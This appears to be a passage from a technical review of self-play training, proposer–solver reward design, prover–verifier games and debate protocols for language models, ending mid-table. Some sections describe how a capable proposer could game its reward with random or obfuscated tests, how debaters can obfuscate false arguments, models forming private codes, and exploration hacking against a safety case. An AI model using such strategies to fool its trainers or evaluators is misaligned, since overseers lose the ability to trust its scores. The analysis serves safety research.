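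Other designs restrict the proposer in different ways. *J-Zero* (2026) adds terms for diversity and validity to the proposer's reward and calls the result "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum". *DUEL* (2026), in which a solver judges true and false claims about images, keeps the game zero-sum but limits which claims the proposer may write. The paper proves that if the proposer can adjust the difficulty of true and false claims separately, the solver is equally accurate on both at equilibrium. This rules out a solver that does well on true claims just by calling everything true, but it does not determine how accurate the solver will be.

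Dennis and colleagues replace failure with regret, the gap between an agent's reward and the reward the best policy would have received in the same environment. In the table above, policy A's largest regret is 100 and policy B's is 1, so minimising the worst regret selects B. Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, they train a second agent and reward the adversary for the difference between the two agents' scores. Both agents fail in an impossible maze, so the adversary gets no reward for building one. They prove that if the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then every policy that minimises the worst regret also succeeds wherever success is possible.

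Rewarding the adversary for the agent's regret can also stall learning. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that once the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible, the adversary keeps choosing environments where regret can't be reduced further. The agent then never sees other environments where it may still have a lot to learn.

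### Rewards for intermediate difficulty

Most language-model systems use a simpler fix. They estimate the solve rate s from a few attempts and give the proposer zero reward, or a penalty, when all the attempts fail or all succeed.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the proposer a reward of 1 − s when the solver's success rate s is strictly between 0 and 1, and zero otherwise. They explain that trivial and unsolvable tasks carry little learning signal. The reward is highest for problems that the solver almost always fails, although they describe it as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty. *π-Play* (2026) rescales the same reward so that it equals 1 when the solver succeeds exactly once.

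*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a tent-shaped reward, 1 − 2|s − ½|, which peaks at s = ½. The paper justifies this with a lower bound on how far the solver is from an optimal one. The bound is proportional to s(1 − s), so it is also largest at one half. However, R-Zero has no answer key, so its s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. A question with no correct answer can therefore earn the full reward if half of the solver's guesses happen to match.

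The reward in *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also peaks at one half, and is a bell-shaped function of the variance $s(1-s)$. More generally, a reward of the form $s^a(1-s)^b$ peaks at $a/(a+b)$, so a designer can put the peak anywhere between 0 and 1. *GASP* (2026) uses two rewards of this form, each scaled to a maximum of 1: a "lemma" reward proportional to $s^5(1-s)^5$, which peaks at 0.5, and a "lift" reward proportional to $s(1-s)^9$, which peaks at 0.1.

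Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, apply the idea to software repair. In their system, SSR, the proposer breaks a working codebase and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver sees the tests that the proposer removed or weakened and has to make the code pass them again. The proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the validity checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8\,s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \end{cases}$$

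For valid bugs, the SSR reward equals 1.8 times the Absolute Zero reward minus 0.8, so the two rewards rank valid problems in the same order. Both systems give −1 for an invalid proposal, which in SSR is only slightly worse than the reward for a valid bug with a solve rate of 0 or 1.

The table shows what each formula would pay if the solver made eight attempts.

| Reward | 0 of 8 solved | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
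|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| π-Play | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| SSR | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.58 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| GASP, lemma | 0 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| GASP, lift | 0 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

### The optimal solve rate

Under the Absolute Zero reward, a problem with a tiny solve rate looks ideal, but the proposer cannot aim for one safely. If each attempt succeeds with a probability p close to zero, all eight attempts will probably fail and the proposer will earn nothing. Its expected reward is the average of 1 − s, minus the part that comes from groups with no successes:

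$$R(p) = (1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

Groups in which every attempt succeeds need no correction, because 1 − s is already zero. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives $(1-p)^7 = 1/8$, so p is about 0.26 and the expected reward is about 0.65. Wei and colleagues make the same argument for SSR's reward and estimate from a graph that the optimum is around 0.2.

The optimal success rate falls as the number of attempts grows, from 0.37 with four attempts to 0.17 with sixteen and 0.06 with sixty-four, because a larger group is more likely to include a rare success. A developer who adds attempts to get a better estimate also rewards the proposer for writing harder problems. The tent-shaped reward doesn't have this side effect, since its expected value peaks at a success rate of one half for any group size.

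Theoretical results tend to favour problems that the solver gets right half the time. *GenEnv* (2025) shows that the expected squared size of the solver's update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, so it is largest at p = 0.5. But the practical difference may be small. GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if the group contains at least one success and one failure, and with eight attempts this happens 99% of the time at p = 0.5 and 91% of the time at p = 0.26. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at p = 0.5, final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

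It is also unclear how well proposers learn to hit any target. Wei and colleagues compared their reward with one that ignores the solver and gives +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. The solve-rate version's advantage was largely negligible. They suggest that the proposer can learn little from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard. The reward curve is also flat near its peak. Under the Absolute Zero reward, any p from 0.16 to 0.39 gives at least 90% of the maximum. A solve rate also measures only difficulty. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that the solver can learn more from one problem than from another with the same solve rate.

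The difficulty the proposer should aim for also changes as the solver learns. *DARC* models the solver's chance of success as an S-shaped function of its ability minus the question's difficulty. If ability is 0 and difficulty is 0.1, the solver succeeds 47.5% of the time, so a proposer aiming for 50% makes its questions slightly easier. But if the solver's ability meanwhile rises to 0.3, it would succeed on the original question 55% of the time, and the proposer should have made the question harder. *DARC* proves that the direction in which the proposer should adjust difficulty reverses in this way whenever the difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability and the proposer's step is small enough.

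Difficulty can oscillate because the proposer adjusts to the solver with a lag, which smaller solver updates reduce. This differs from the cycling of a non-transitive game. In the model, a solver with higher ability is better at every question, so a new solver never loses to an old one.

### How a capable proposer can stop the solver from learning

Wei and colleagues argue in an appendix that a sufficiently intelligent proposer can earn its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing useful. In Go or chess, by contrast, they expect enough self-play to produce superhuman players. Their argument about the proposer–solver game is theoretical, and they describe two strategies the proposer could use.

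A "dominant challenger" is a proposer that can keep the solve rate at the value that maximises its reward, whatever the solver does. If the proposer writes the tests, it can write one that ignores the solver's work and passes at random with probability 0.26. Requiring tests to be deterministic does not help much, because the test can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the submitted code. The same code then always gets the same result, but different repairs still pass or fail by chance. If the original code also has to pass, the test can recognise it and let it through. A simple check for randomness, which runs the random test twice on the same code and rejects it if the results differ, will still accept it about 62% of the time.

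Success in such a game would have nothing to do with the quality of the repair, so the solver's updates would be noise. The scores would still look healthy. The solve rate would be at the target, and most groups would contain both successes and failures, so GRPO would keep updating the solver.

Taking the tests away from the proposer does not fully solve this, because the proposer can put the random failure in the code itself and obfuscate the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find the change. The solver's best response is then to do nothing. Wei and colleagues concede in a footnote that the proposer's strategy is "not technically a dominant strategy", because the solver could make the code worse and push the solve rate below the optimum. But the solver has no incentive to do so, since that would lower its own reward.

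A "tunnel-vision challenger" needs much less freedom. It picks one kind of problem and only ever adjusts how hard it is in one way. Wei and colleagues' example is long multiplication, where the proposer adds digits whenever the solver improves. No solver can multiply numbers of unlimited length, so some length always produces the solve rate that the reward favors. In software, the proposer could hide one type of bug under more and more obfuscation.

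The proposer could also chain several medium-difficulty problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each problem right 70% of the time, independently, it solves a chain of four 24% of the time. When the solver reaches 90% per problem, the proposer can keep the solve rate near 25% with chains of 13, and at 99% it needs chains of about 135. The solver has made real progress, cutting its error rate per problem from 30% to 1%, but only on this one kind of problem. Neither the solve rate nor the proposer's reward would show that the training had become so narrow.

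Wei and colleagues say this strategy also applies to systems such as Absolute Zero, where an interpreter checks the answers. Absolute Zero's prompt to the proposer includes some past tasks and an instruction to write something different, but the difficulty reward doesn't enforce this instruction. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* rewards the structure of a problem, using recent medium-difficulty problems as a reference, so that the proposer gains less from just making problems bigger.

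R-Zero penalises repetition by grouping the questions in a batch by shared wording and subtracting each group's share of the batch from the reward, so a batch of near-identical questions gets no reward. This would probably catch multiplication problems that differ only in their digits, but it might miss the same exercise in varied wording. The penalty also applies only within a batch, so a proposer can repeat questions from earlier batches without being penalised.

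### The proposed limits on self-play

Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should not want enough self-play for the proposer to find its best strategy. They mainly recommend grounding the proposer in large and varied real-world data, such as code repositories or documents. SPICE does this with text. It draws a document at random, the proposer bases a question and its answer on the document, and the solver has to answer without seeing it. The proposer therefore can't stick to one subject, although it could still ask for ever more obscure details.

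They also recommend keeping the proposer close to the behaviour its instructions describe and stopping before it reaches the tunnel-vision strategy. It can still learn to pass the validity checks and roughly judge difficulty. Kuba and colleagues' KL penalty is one way to limit how far it moves.

Finally, they warn against using self-play to improve natural language without continued grounding in how people currently write, because two models that train together can develop an efficient private code. Learning to cooperate with people also requires grounding in how people behave. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Self-play would teach a model to accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

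### Where the two arguments part

Kuba and colleagues expect self-play to work in this game because both players write tokens. Both players also write tokens in SSR, where one model plays both roles, so a shared action space cannot explain the difference between the optimistic argument and the pessimistic one.

Language Self-Play and SSR differ in who controls the score. In Language Self-Play, a separate reward model judges the answers, so the proposer cannot insert a random test. In SSR, the proposer writes both the bug and the tests. Whether the simplest version of the dominant challenger works depends on who controls the score, but tunnel vision works even with a perfect judge.

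The arguments also assume different proposers. Wei and colleagues consider one that has found its best strategy, though they say even a superintelligent proposer might not find it without knowing it is in such a game. Kuba and colleagues train a small model with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The weak effect of solve-rate feedback in SSR suggests that current proposers are far from fully exploiting their reward. If so, the problem could get worse as proposers become more capable or train longer.

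The proposer–solver game would still have difficulties if it were strictly zero-sum, because the proposer would set impossible problems. A proposer with enough freedom can make the result independent of the solver's skill, which no legal opening move in chess or Go can do.

If two agents are compared by how often each solves the other's problems, and both proposers hold the solve rate at 0.26 against any solver, the agents always tie. A better solver gains nothing, so the resulting training failure is drift. This isn't a case of non-transitivity either, because agents that always tie can't beat one another in a cycle.

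### An illustration with two skills

The earlier made-up example of algebra and geometry also shows how these rewards affect cycling. The proposer sets problems in either subject, and the table gives the solve rate for three kinds of solver.

| | Algebra problem | Geometry problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver knows only algebra** | 1 | 0 |
| **Solver knows only geometry** | 0 | 1 |
| **Solver knows both** | 1 | 1 |

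If the solver has room for only one skill and the proposer earns 1 − s, even for impossible problems, best responses cycle as before. The top two rows are the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In the only equilibrium, the proposer and solver both choose each subject half the time.

If the solver has room for both skills, the cycle disappears, because knowing both is a dominant strategy: it does at least as well as the others against any proposer. (It is only weakly dominant, since a specialist does equally well on its own subject.)

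The usual fix changes the one-skill case. Suppose a specialist solver gets 90% of problems right in its own subject, and the proposer earns the Absolute Zero reward with eight attempts per problem. The proposer then earns 0.10 on average for problems in that subject. If the solver still gets 26% of the other subject right, switching earns the proposer 0.65, so it switches and the cycle continues. But if the solver has completely forgotten the other subject, switching earns nothing. The proposer stays with the subject the solver knows, the solver keeps practising it, and neither gains by changing alone. The cycle continues only if the solver gets more than about 1.5% of problems right in the neglected subject. Below that rate, the game settles into an equilibrium where the solver practises one subject and never relearns the other.

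## Which prover–verifier games have good equilibria

Some prover–verifier games also have bad equilibria, in which the verifier learns nothing from the prover. Whether a game has them depends largely on which player moves first.

### Completeness and soundness

The standard for a good outcome comes from interactive proofs. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it to answer yes when the correct answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can get it to answer yes when the correct answer is no. In the blue-plus game, a verifier is both complete and sound if it looks at the coordinates it receives and answers yes only when it sees a blue plus there. A verifier that answers yes to any coordinates is complete but not sound. One that always answers no is sound, but no prover can convince it when there is a blue plus.

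*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) adopts the usual definition from complexity theory, under which a protocol is valid if its worst-case chance of rejecting a true claim and its worst-case chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. This much error is tolerable because repeating the check can reduce it. If a verifier never rejects a good proof but a prover can fool it 40% of the time, a false claim passes all of five independent checks only about 1% of the time.

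### Eight orders of play

Anil and colleagues give each player a loss to minimise. Let x be the problem, z the prover's message, y the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p(y | x, z) the probability that the verifier assigns to y. The losses are

$$L_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log p(y \mid x,z)], \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log p(1 \mid x,z)]$$

As in the blue-plus game, only the verifier's loss depends on whether yes is correct. If the verifier puts 90% on yes, the prover's loss is 0.11 whatever the correct answer is. The verifier's loss is 0.11 if the correct answer is yes and 2.30 if it is no.

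The players can choose their strategies at the same time or one after the other, and they can see the problem before, between or after those choices. This gives eight games. For each one, Anil and colleagues ask whether being an equilibrium is necessary for a protocol to be complete and sound, and whether it is sufficient.

| Order | Necessary | Sufficient | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | yes | yes | none |
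| Verifier, problem, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both together, problem | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Problem, both together | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Prover, problem, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |

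The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy. If the problem is whether 91 is prime, the verifier can adopt the rule "always answer no" and get zero loss without reading a message, but the same rule gives the wrong answer for 97. Ordinary training avoids this because one set of weights has to handle many problems, although a verifier that memorised a small training set would be almost as trivial.

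The other two failures are easiest to see in a small game from the paper's appendix. The problem is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either report the bit truthfully or always send a blank.

Suppose the prover commits first. If it commits to the truth, the verifier answers no with certainty whenever the bit is 0, and the prover's loss is infinite. If it commits to blanks, the verifier's best answer is 50% on every problem, and the prover's loss is 0.69. The prover therefore chooses to send nothing useful, which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone, after the media tactic of burying facts in noise. This result depends on the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a confident no far more than it rewards a confident yes, so the prover prefers a verifier that is always unsure. If the prover's reward were the probability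 of a yes, both strategies would earn 0.5 on average and it would have no preference.

When both players choose simultaneously, blanks are still an equilibrium, but for a different reason. Suppose the prover always sends a blank and the verifier answers 50% whatever it receives. The verifier gains nothing by learning to trust a truthful 1, because the prover never sends one, and the prover gains nothing by sending truthful 1s, because the verifier ignores them. A good protocol is also an equilibrium of this game, but both players would have to change strategy to reach it.

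Neither problem arises if the verifier commits to a rule before the prover moves and before the problem instance is chosen. If the rule is complete and sound, the prover's best response is to supply a proof wherever one exists, and the verifier's loss is zero. Any other rule gives the verifier a positive loss, because no prover can get some true claim accepted if the rule is incomplete, and the prover can find a false claim that the verifier accepts if it is unsound. The verifier would do better with a complete and sound rule, so only such rules are equilibria.

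The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, that the prover always finds its best response, and that the prover is deterministic. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the result fails without these restrictions on the players' strategies. In some games with a valid protocol, a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. A made-up case shows how a verifier with a lower average error can be invalid. Suppose a prover can fool one verifier 40% of the time on every false claim, and can fool another every time on 1% of false claims but never on the rest. Only the first verifier is valid, since repetition will never catch that 1%, but minimising average error favours the second. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore distinguish training for average loss from training for worst-case loss, and propose a protocol with several rounds of messages to overcome the limits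 of the single-message game.

### What gradient descent finds

A good equilibrium is of little use if training can't reach it. Anil and colleagues analyse whether training can reach it, using a slightly larger version of the one-bit game called the binary erasure channel. The prover in this game can mix truthful messages and blanks but can never send the wrong bit.

Let a be the share of 1-bits that the prover reports truthfully, and b the share of 0-bits. Ignoring a small smoothing term, a verifier that has fully adapted to the prover reads a blank as a 1 with probability

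$$\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

When a = b = 0.5, the verifier answers yes to a blank with probability 50%. It answers yes to a reported 1 with probability near 100%, so the prover reports more of its 1s and a rises. It almost never answers yes to a reported 0, so the prover sends more blanks in place of 0s and b falls. By the time a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, a blank gets a yes with probability only 20%, which gives the prover even more reason to report the remaining 1s. Eventually the prover reports every 1, and the verifier answers yes only to a reported 1. Anil and colleagues prove that simultaneous gradient descent converges to this protocol from any start in which the prover uses every permitted message, as long as the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

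They also prove that if the prover moves first, gradient descent instead leads it to send only blanks, even though the payoffs are the same. If the prover treats the verifier as fixed, a reported 1 has a higher payoff than a blank. But a prover that anticipates the verifier's reaction also accounts for how each reported 1 makes a blank stronger evidence against a 1, so it stops reporting.

### The two experiments

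In the first experiment, small networks played the erasure game with 16 possible messages and learned the right protocol after about 400 iterations. In the second, each image was a 10×10 grid containing one red or blue plus sign, and the verifier could look at only part of the grid.

Accuracy during training is a poor measure of success, because the verifier may have learned to spot a "tell" in the prover's messages instead of checking the proof. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways: by training the prover further against it, and by optimising the messages directly. In the erasure game, the frozen verifier accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. In the image task it did the same against the retrained prover and scored 0.99 against optimised messages. A verifier trained with a prover that always shared its goal accepted every true claim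 but scored zero on false ones in both tasks. (The paper's tables label these scores precision and their captions call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity can be zero when the verifier accepts every true claim.)

The image result comes from the best of four random seeds, at the checkpoint where the verifier did best against optimised messages. Anil and colleagues chose the checkpoint this way because the verifier's performance "tends to fluctuate all throughout training". They did not test whether old provers had started to beat the verifier again, so it is unclear whether the fluctuation was cycling.

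The experiments did not play the verifier-first game either, because working out how a prover will respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. Instead, Anil and colleagues updated the prover and verifier in alternation. Every verifier-first equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so they looked for a Nash equilibrium and used the attacks on the frozen verifier to check whether it was good. To make the coordination problem less likely, they first trained the prover on the task so that its early messages would carry some information about the answer, but training it to convergence beforehand made the results worse.

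### The version for language models

Kirchner and colleagues adapt the theory to a verifier that scores written solutions. In their version, completeness means that the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model class, so soundness guarantees nothing against provers from a stronger class.

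Their Theorem 1 states that a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for both properties. The theorem has three main assumptions. The provers can implement any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. The verifier minimises its classification error on an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions. A prover always gets a higher reward for a solution that fits its role (correct if helpful, incorrect if sneaky) than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it gets a higher reward for a convincing one than for an unconvincing one.

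Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models do not meet these assumptions. Such models give random answers and can represent only some of the possible mappings. Training is also not guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. The researchers instead aim for an approximate local equilibrium and a verifier that resists a limited set of attacks, so the theorem does not guarantee their experimental results.

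### Debate and obfuscated arguments

A verifier that cannot check a long argument alone might get help from a second model. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person judges. The debaters break the question into smaller claims and follow one disputed claim at a time until they reach one the judge can settle directly. An honest debater with unlimited computing power can always find the false claim and lead the judge to it.

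Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that dishonest debaters can exploit the limits of real debaters. Their example is RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to have publicly factored, though quick tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has prime factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but cannot say which without making progress on factoring the number. Repeating the split within whichever half is chosen produces an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate.

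The judge cannot easily penalise such arguments, because a dishonest critic can also claim that a long honest proof must contain an error somewhere. In both cases nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge, since the two arguments look so different. They were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, defends it, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

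They concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search would find a flaw in an argument, either because the argument is short or because only many flaws together could overturn it.

### Prover–estimator debate

Prover–estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, removes the requirement that the critic find the flaw. This account follows the 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues), which corrects an error in the main theorem of the earlier preprint.

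The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for which of them are true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob gives new probabilities for its parts. In round k, counting down to 0, Alice earns

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\,(m_k - p_k)$$

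and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the subclaim, m is the answer implied by a random draw from his new probabilities, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. In the last round, human judgement replaces m. Suppose Bob put a subclaim at 90% but his new probabilities make it true only 60% of the time. If Alice said "too high", she earns 0.3 on average before scaling. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer to the main question matches a draw from Bob's first estimate.

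Now suppose that Alice obfuscates with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. She also gets no starting reward, because Bob has rejected her answer. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess the false subclaim to win.

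If an honest Alice offers a correct proof with 100 steps, a dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 99% probability of being correct. His claim denies her conclusion, but each probability is off by only 1%, so she earns almost nothing for challenging any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A proof that needs all 100 steps has ρ = 100. If a conclusion needs a majority of studies to support it and two-thirds do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ = 4.

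For a stable argument with d levels, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. Against any dishonest Alice, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average reward close to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice is therefore nearly always right in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she moves first.

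Letting the prover move first ruined the equilibrium in Anil and colleagues' game because their prover always argues for "yes" and can gain by keeping the verifier unsure. Alice instead chooses which answer to defend, and she earns most when it is correct. She has to move first because the proof constructs Bob by querying a fixed Alice many times.

The protocol has several limits:

- It rejects correct arguments that are unstable, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending those to a proof checker instead.
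- The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong on a particular one.
- The bound on Bob's size contains the factor $2^{3q}$ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q = 10.
- The procedure that constructs Bob cannot be run, because each step needs the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

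### A debate in which honesty dominates

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace Bob's estimates with random checks. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, but most do not. She must have wrongly counted at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she claims only 50 of 99, one wrongly counted paper could change the result, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive and she loses. In both cases, Bob can challenge her without knowing which papers she wrongly counted.

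Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy for both players on every question, as long as Alice can find a stable argument and answer its subclaims. This removes the reason to cycle, as it did for the solver that knew both algebra and geometry. The earlier protocol guarantees only that each dishonest Alice loses to some Bob, possibly a different Bob for each Alice. Li and colleagues say that dominant strategies are much easier to train for in practice, but they report no training runs.

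The incentive to be honest may also be weak. A false answer loses a single debate with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With five levels, this bound is about one in a thousand for ρ = 4 and one in ten billion for ρ = 100, as in a proof split into 100 steps at every level. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only question the human judge and uses no information about how the judge decides.

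### A safety argument that depends on convergence

All these guarantees describe what happens at equilibrium. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how much can rest on getting there. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, in this case an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their argument needs four claims:

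1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

To support the first claim, they need to show that a good equilibrium exists for models of realistic size, that training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. As evidence of convergence, they propose showing that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. To argue that training can find the global equilibrium, they point out that equilibria are easy to compute when a game fits in a table, but they concede that debate doesn't fit in one. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying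 a strategy so that training won't reinforce it, though they call this prioritization "mostly a hunch". They also list local minima and deliberate manipulation of training by the model as possible failures.

Cycling is not on their list for this claim, but it would invalidate the claim. The second claim doesn't cover two models that are still changing in response to each other, so a low error rate would no longer follow. Diminishing returns would not reveal cycling, because in a zero-sum game both players' scores can stay level while their strategies keep changing. The final checkpoint could also be easy to beat, as in fictitious play.

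One of their proposed checks for exploration hacking would help here too. They suggest freezing Alice, continuing to train Bob against her, and seeing whether her reward falls. If she were partway round a cycle, a newly trained Bob should be able to beat her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always learns from an opponent close to his best response.

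### Oversight leagues

Another approach is to keep the evaluator ahead of the agent throughout training instead of relying on an equilibrium. Bricman's *Hypothesis Subspace* (2022) proposes "oversight leagues", which borrow from AlphaStar's league training. An evaluator trains against the current agent, a mixture of past agents, and simulated future agents. To stay slightly ahead, it also gets extra training that the agent does not, such as on inputs designed to make it err. Bricman reports no experiments.

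One of its assumptions is a "linear capability ordering", under which an agent above some level of capability can game any fixed evaluator, and an agent that improves faster than its evaluator will eventually game it. Another assumption is that even a small lead would be catastrophic, because the agent could use it to make its advantage permanent.

The first part of the ordering is false when the verifier is sound. No prover, however capable, can fool a verifier that checks the patch for a blue plus. The assumption is more plausible for Bricman's intended use, judging whether behaviour fits human values, where nobody knows how to write a sound check.

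Non-transitivity is a problem for the rest. Suppose an evaluator can watch for only two of three tricks at a time: invented sources, hidden arithmetic errors and flattery. It catches the current agent, which invents sources, but misses the flattery that an earlier agent used. Whether the evaluator is ahead depends on which agent it faces, and an agent could fool it by returning to an old trick without becoming more capable. Bricman accepts that without a linear ordering the evaluator might be ahead in some kinds of interaction and behind in others, which would make a lead in all of them hard to enforce.

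Bricman includes past agents so that the evaluator will not forget their tricks. This would be unnecessary if agents could be strictly ranked from weakest to strongest, so the design allows for cases where they cannot. Including past agents works only if the evaluator has enough capacity to remember every trick at once.

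## Experiments that looked for cycles

Theory can identify when self-play could cycle, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does. An unstable score is weak evidence of cycling. A better test is to save players from different stages of training, have them play each other, and count the trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some trios will fit this pattern by chance, and if a coin flip decided every match, one in four would.

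### Programs that fight over a computer

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) counted cycles in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors, which run together in a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells. Code and data share this memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions. Some warriors scatter instructions that halt any process that reaches them, some copy themselves throughout memory, and some search for their opponent before attacking.

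The goal is to be the last warrior running. A two-warrior match spreads two points evenly over its steps, and the warriors still running at each step split that step's points equally. If one dies halfway through, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The scores add up to two as long as at least one warrior survives to the end, so the game is essentially symmetric and zero-sum.

GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and edits old ones, and an evolutionary search keeps the best of each type. The model's weights stay fixed and only the programs evolve, so the experiment tests the choice of opponents, not whether a network forgets old skills as it learns new ones.

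The researchers first evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one specialist, but a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average.

This gap suggests that the game is non-transitive. If the human warriors had a strict ranking, a specialist that matched its target would also match every warrior ranked below it. The specialists for all 294 targets would then match at least half of the human warriors on average. Some specialists may have failed against their own targets, but under a strict ranking the average could fall to 27.9% only if at least a quarter of them had failed.

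Kumar and colleagues then ran a longer version, starting from 96 different human-written warriors. In each round, the search evolved a new champion against the champions of the previous K rounds. Raising K from 1 (only the latest champion) to 10 (the whole history) cut the total number of rings across all runs by 77%.

Part of this drop follows from the objective. In any ring, the newest member loses to one of the two older ones, so a champion that beats all its predecessors cannot complete a ring with them. The 77% figure therefore mostly measures how close the search came to finding champions that beat all their predecessors. The set-up may also have encouraged rings at K = 1, because every round began with all earlier champions in the search pool, so an old champion that beat the latest one was immediately available again.

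Champions improved despite the cycling. The share of 317 human-written warriors that a champion could beat or tie rose over the rounds for every value of K, including K = 1, and one evolved warrior beat 80% of the 317. In Balduzzi and colleagues' terms, the game has a cyclic part that produces rings and a transitive part large enough for champions to improve anyway.

The runs also converged in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues described each champion by its scores against all the human warriors, and these profiles grew more alike across the 96 runs even though the source code did not. Different programs were therefore arriving at similar strengths and weaknesses. The effect was weak and visible only when the researchers pooled many runs. Their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

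### Repeated rock–paper–scissors

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) also had a language model write programs, this time to play 1,000-throw matches of rock–paper–scissors. Random play is an equilibrium, but it does not exploit predictable opponents. A strong program has to find patterns in its opponent's throws without becoming predictable itself.

The method is PSRO with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of reinforcement learning. In each of 20 rounds, the model writes a Python program to beat the equilibrium mixture of earlier programs. The researchers tested the final mixtures against 43 hand-written bots from past competitions. The table gives throws won minus throws lost per match.

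| Method | Average against all bots | Heaviest loss to one bot |
|---|---|---|
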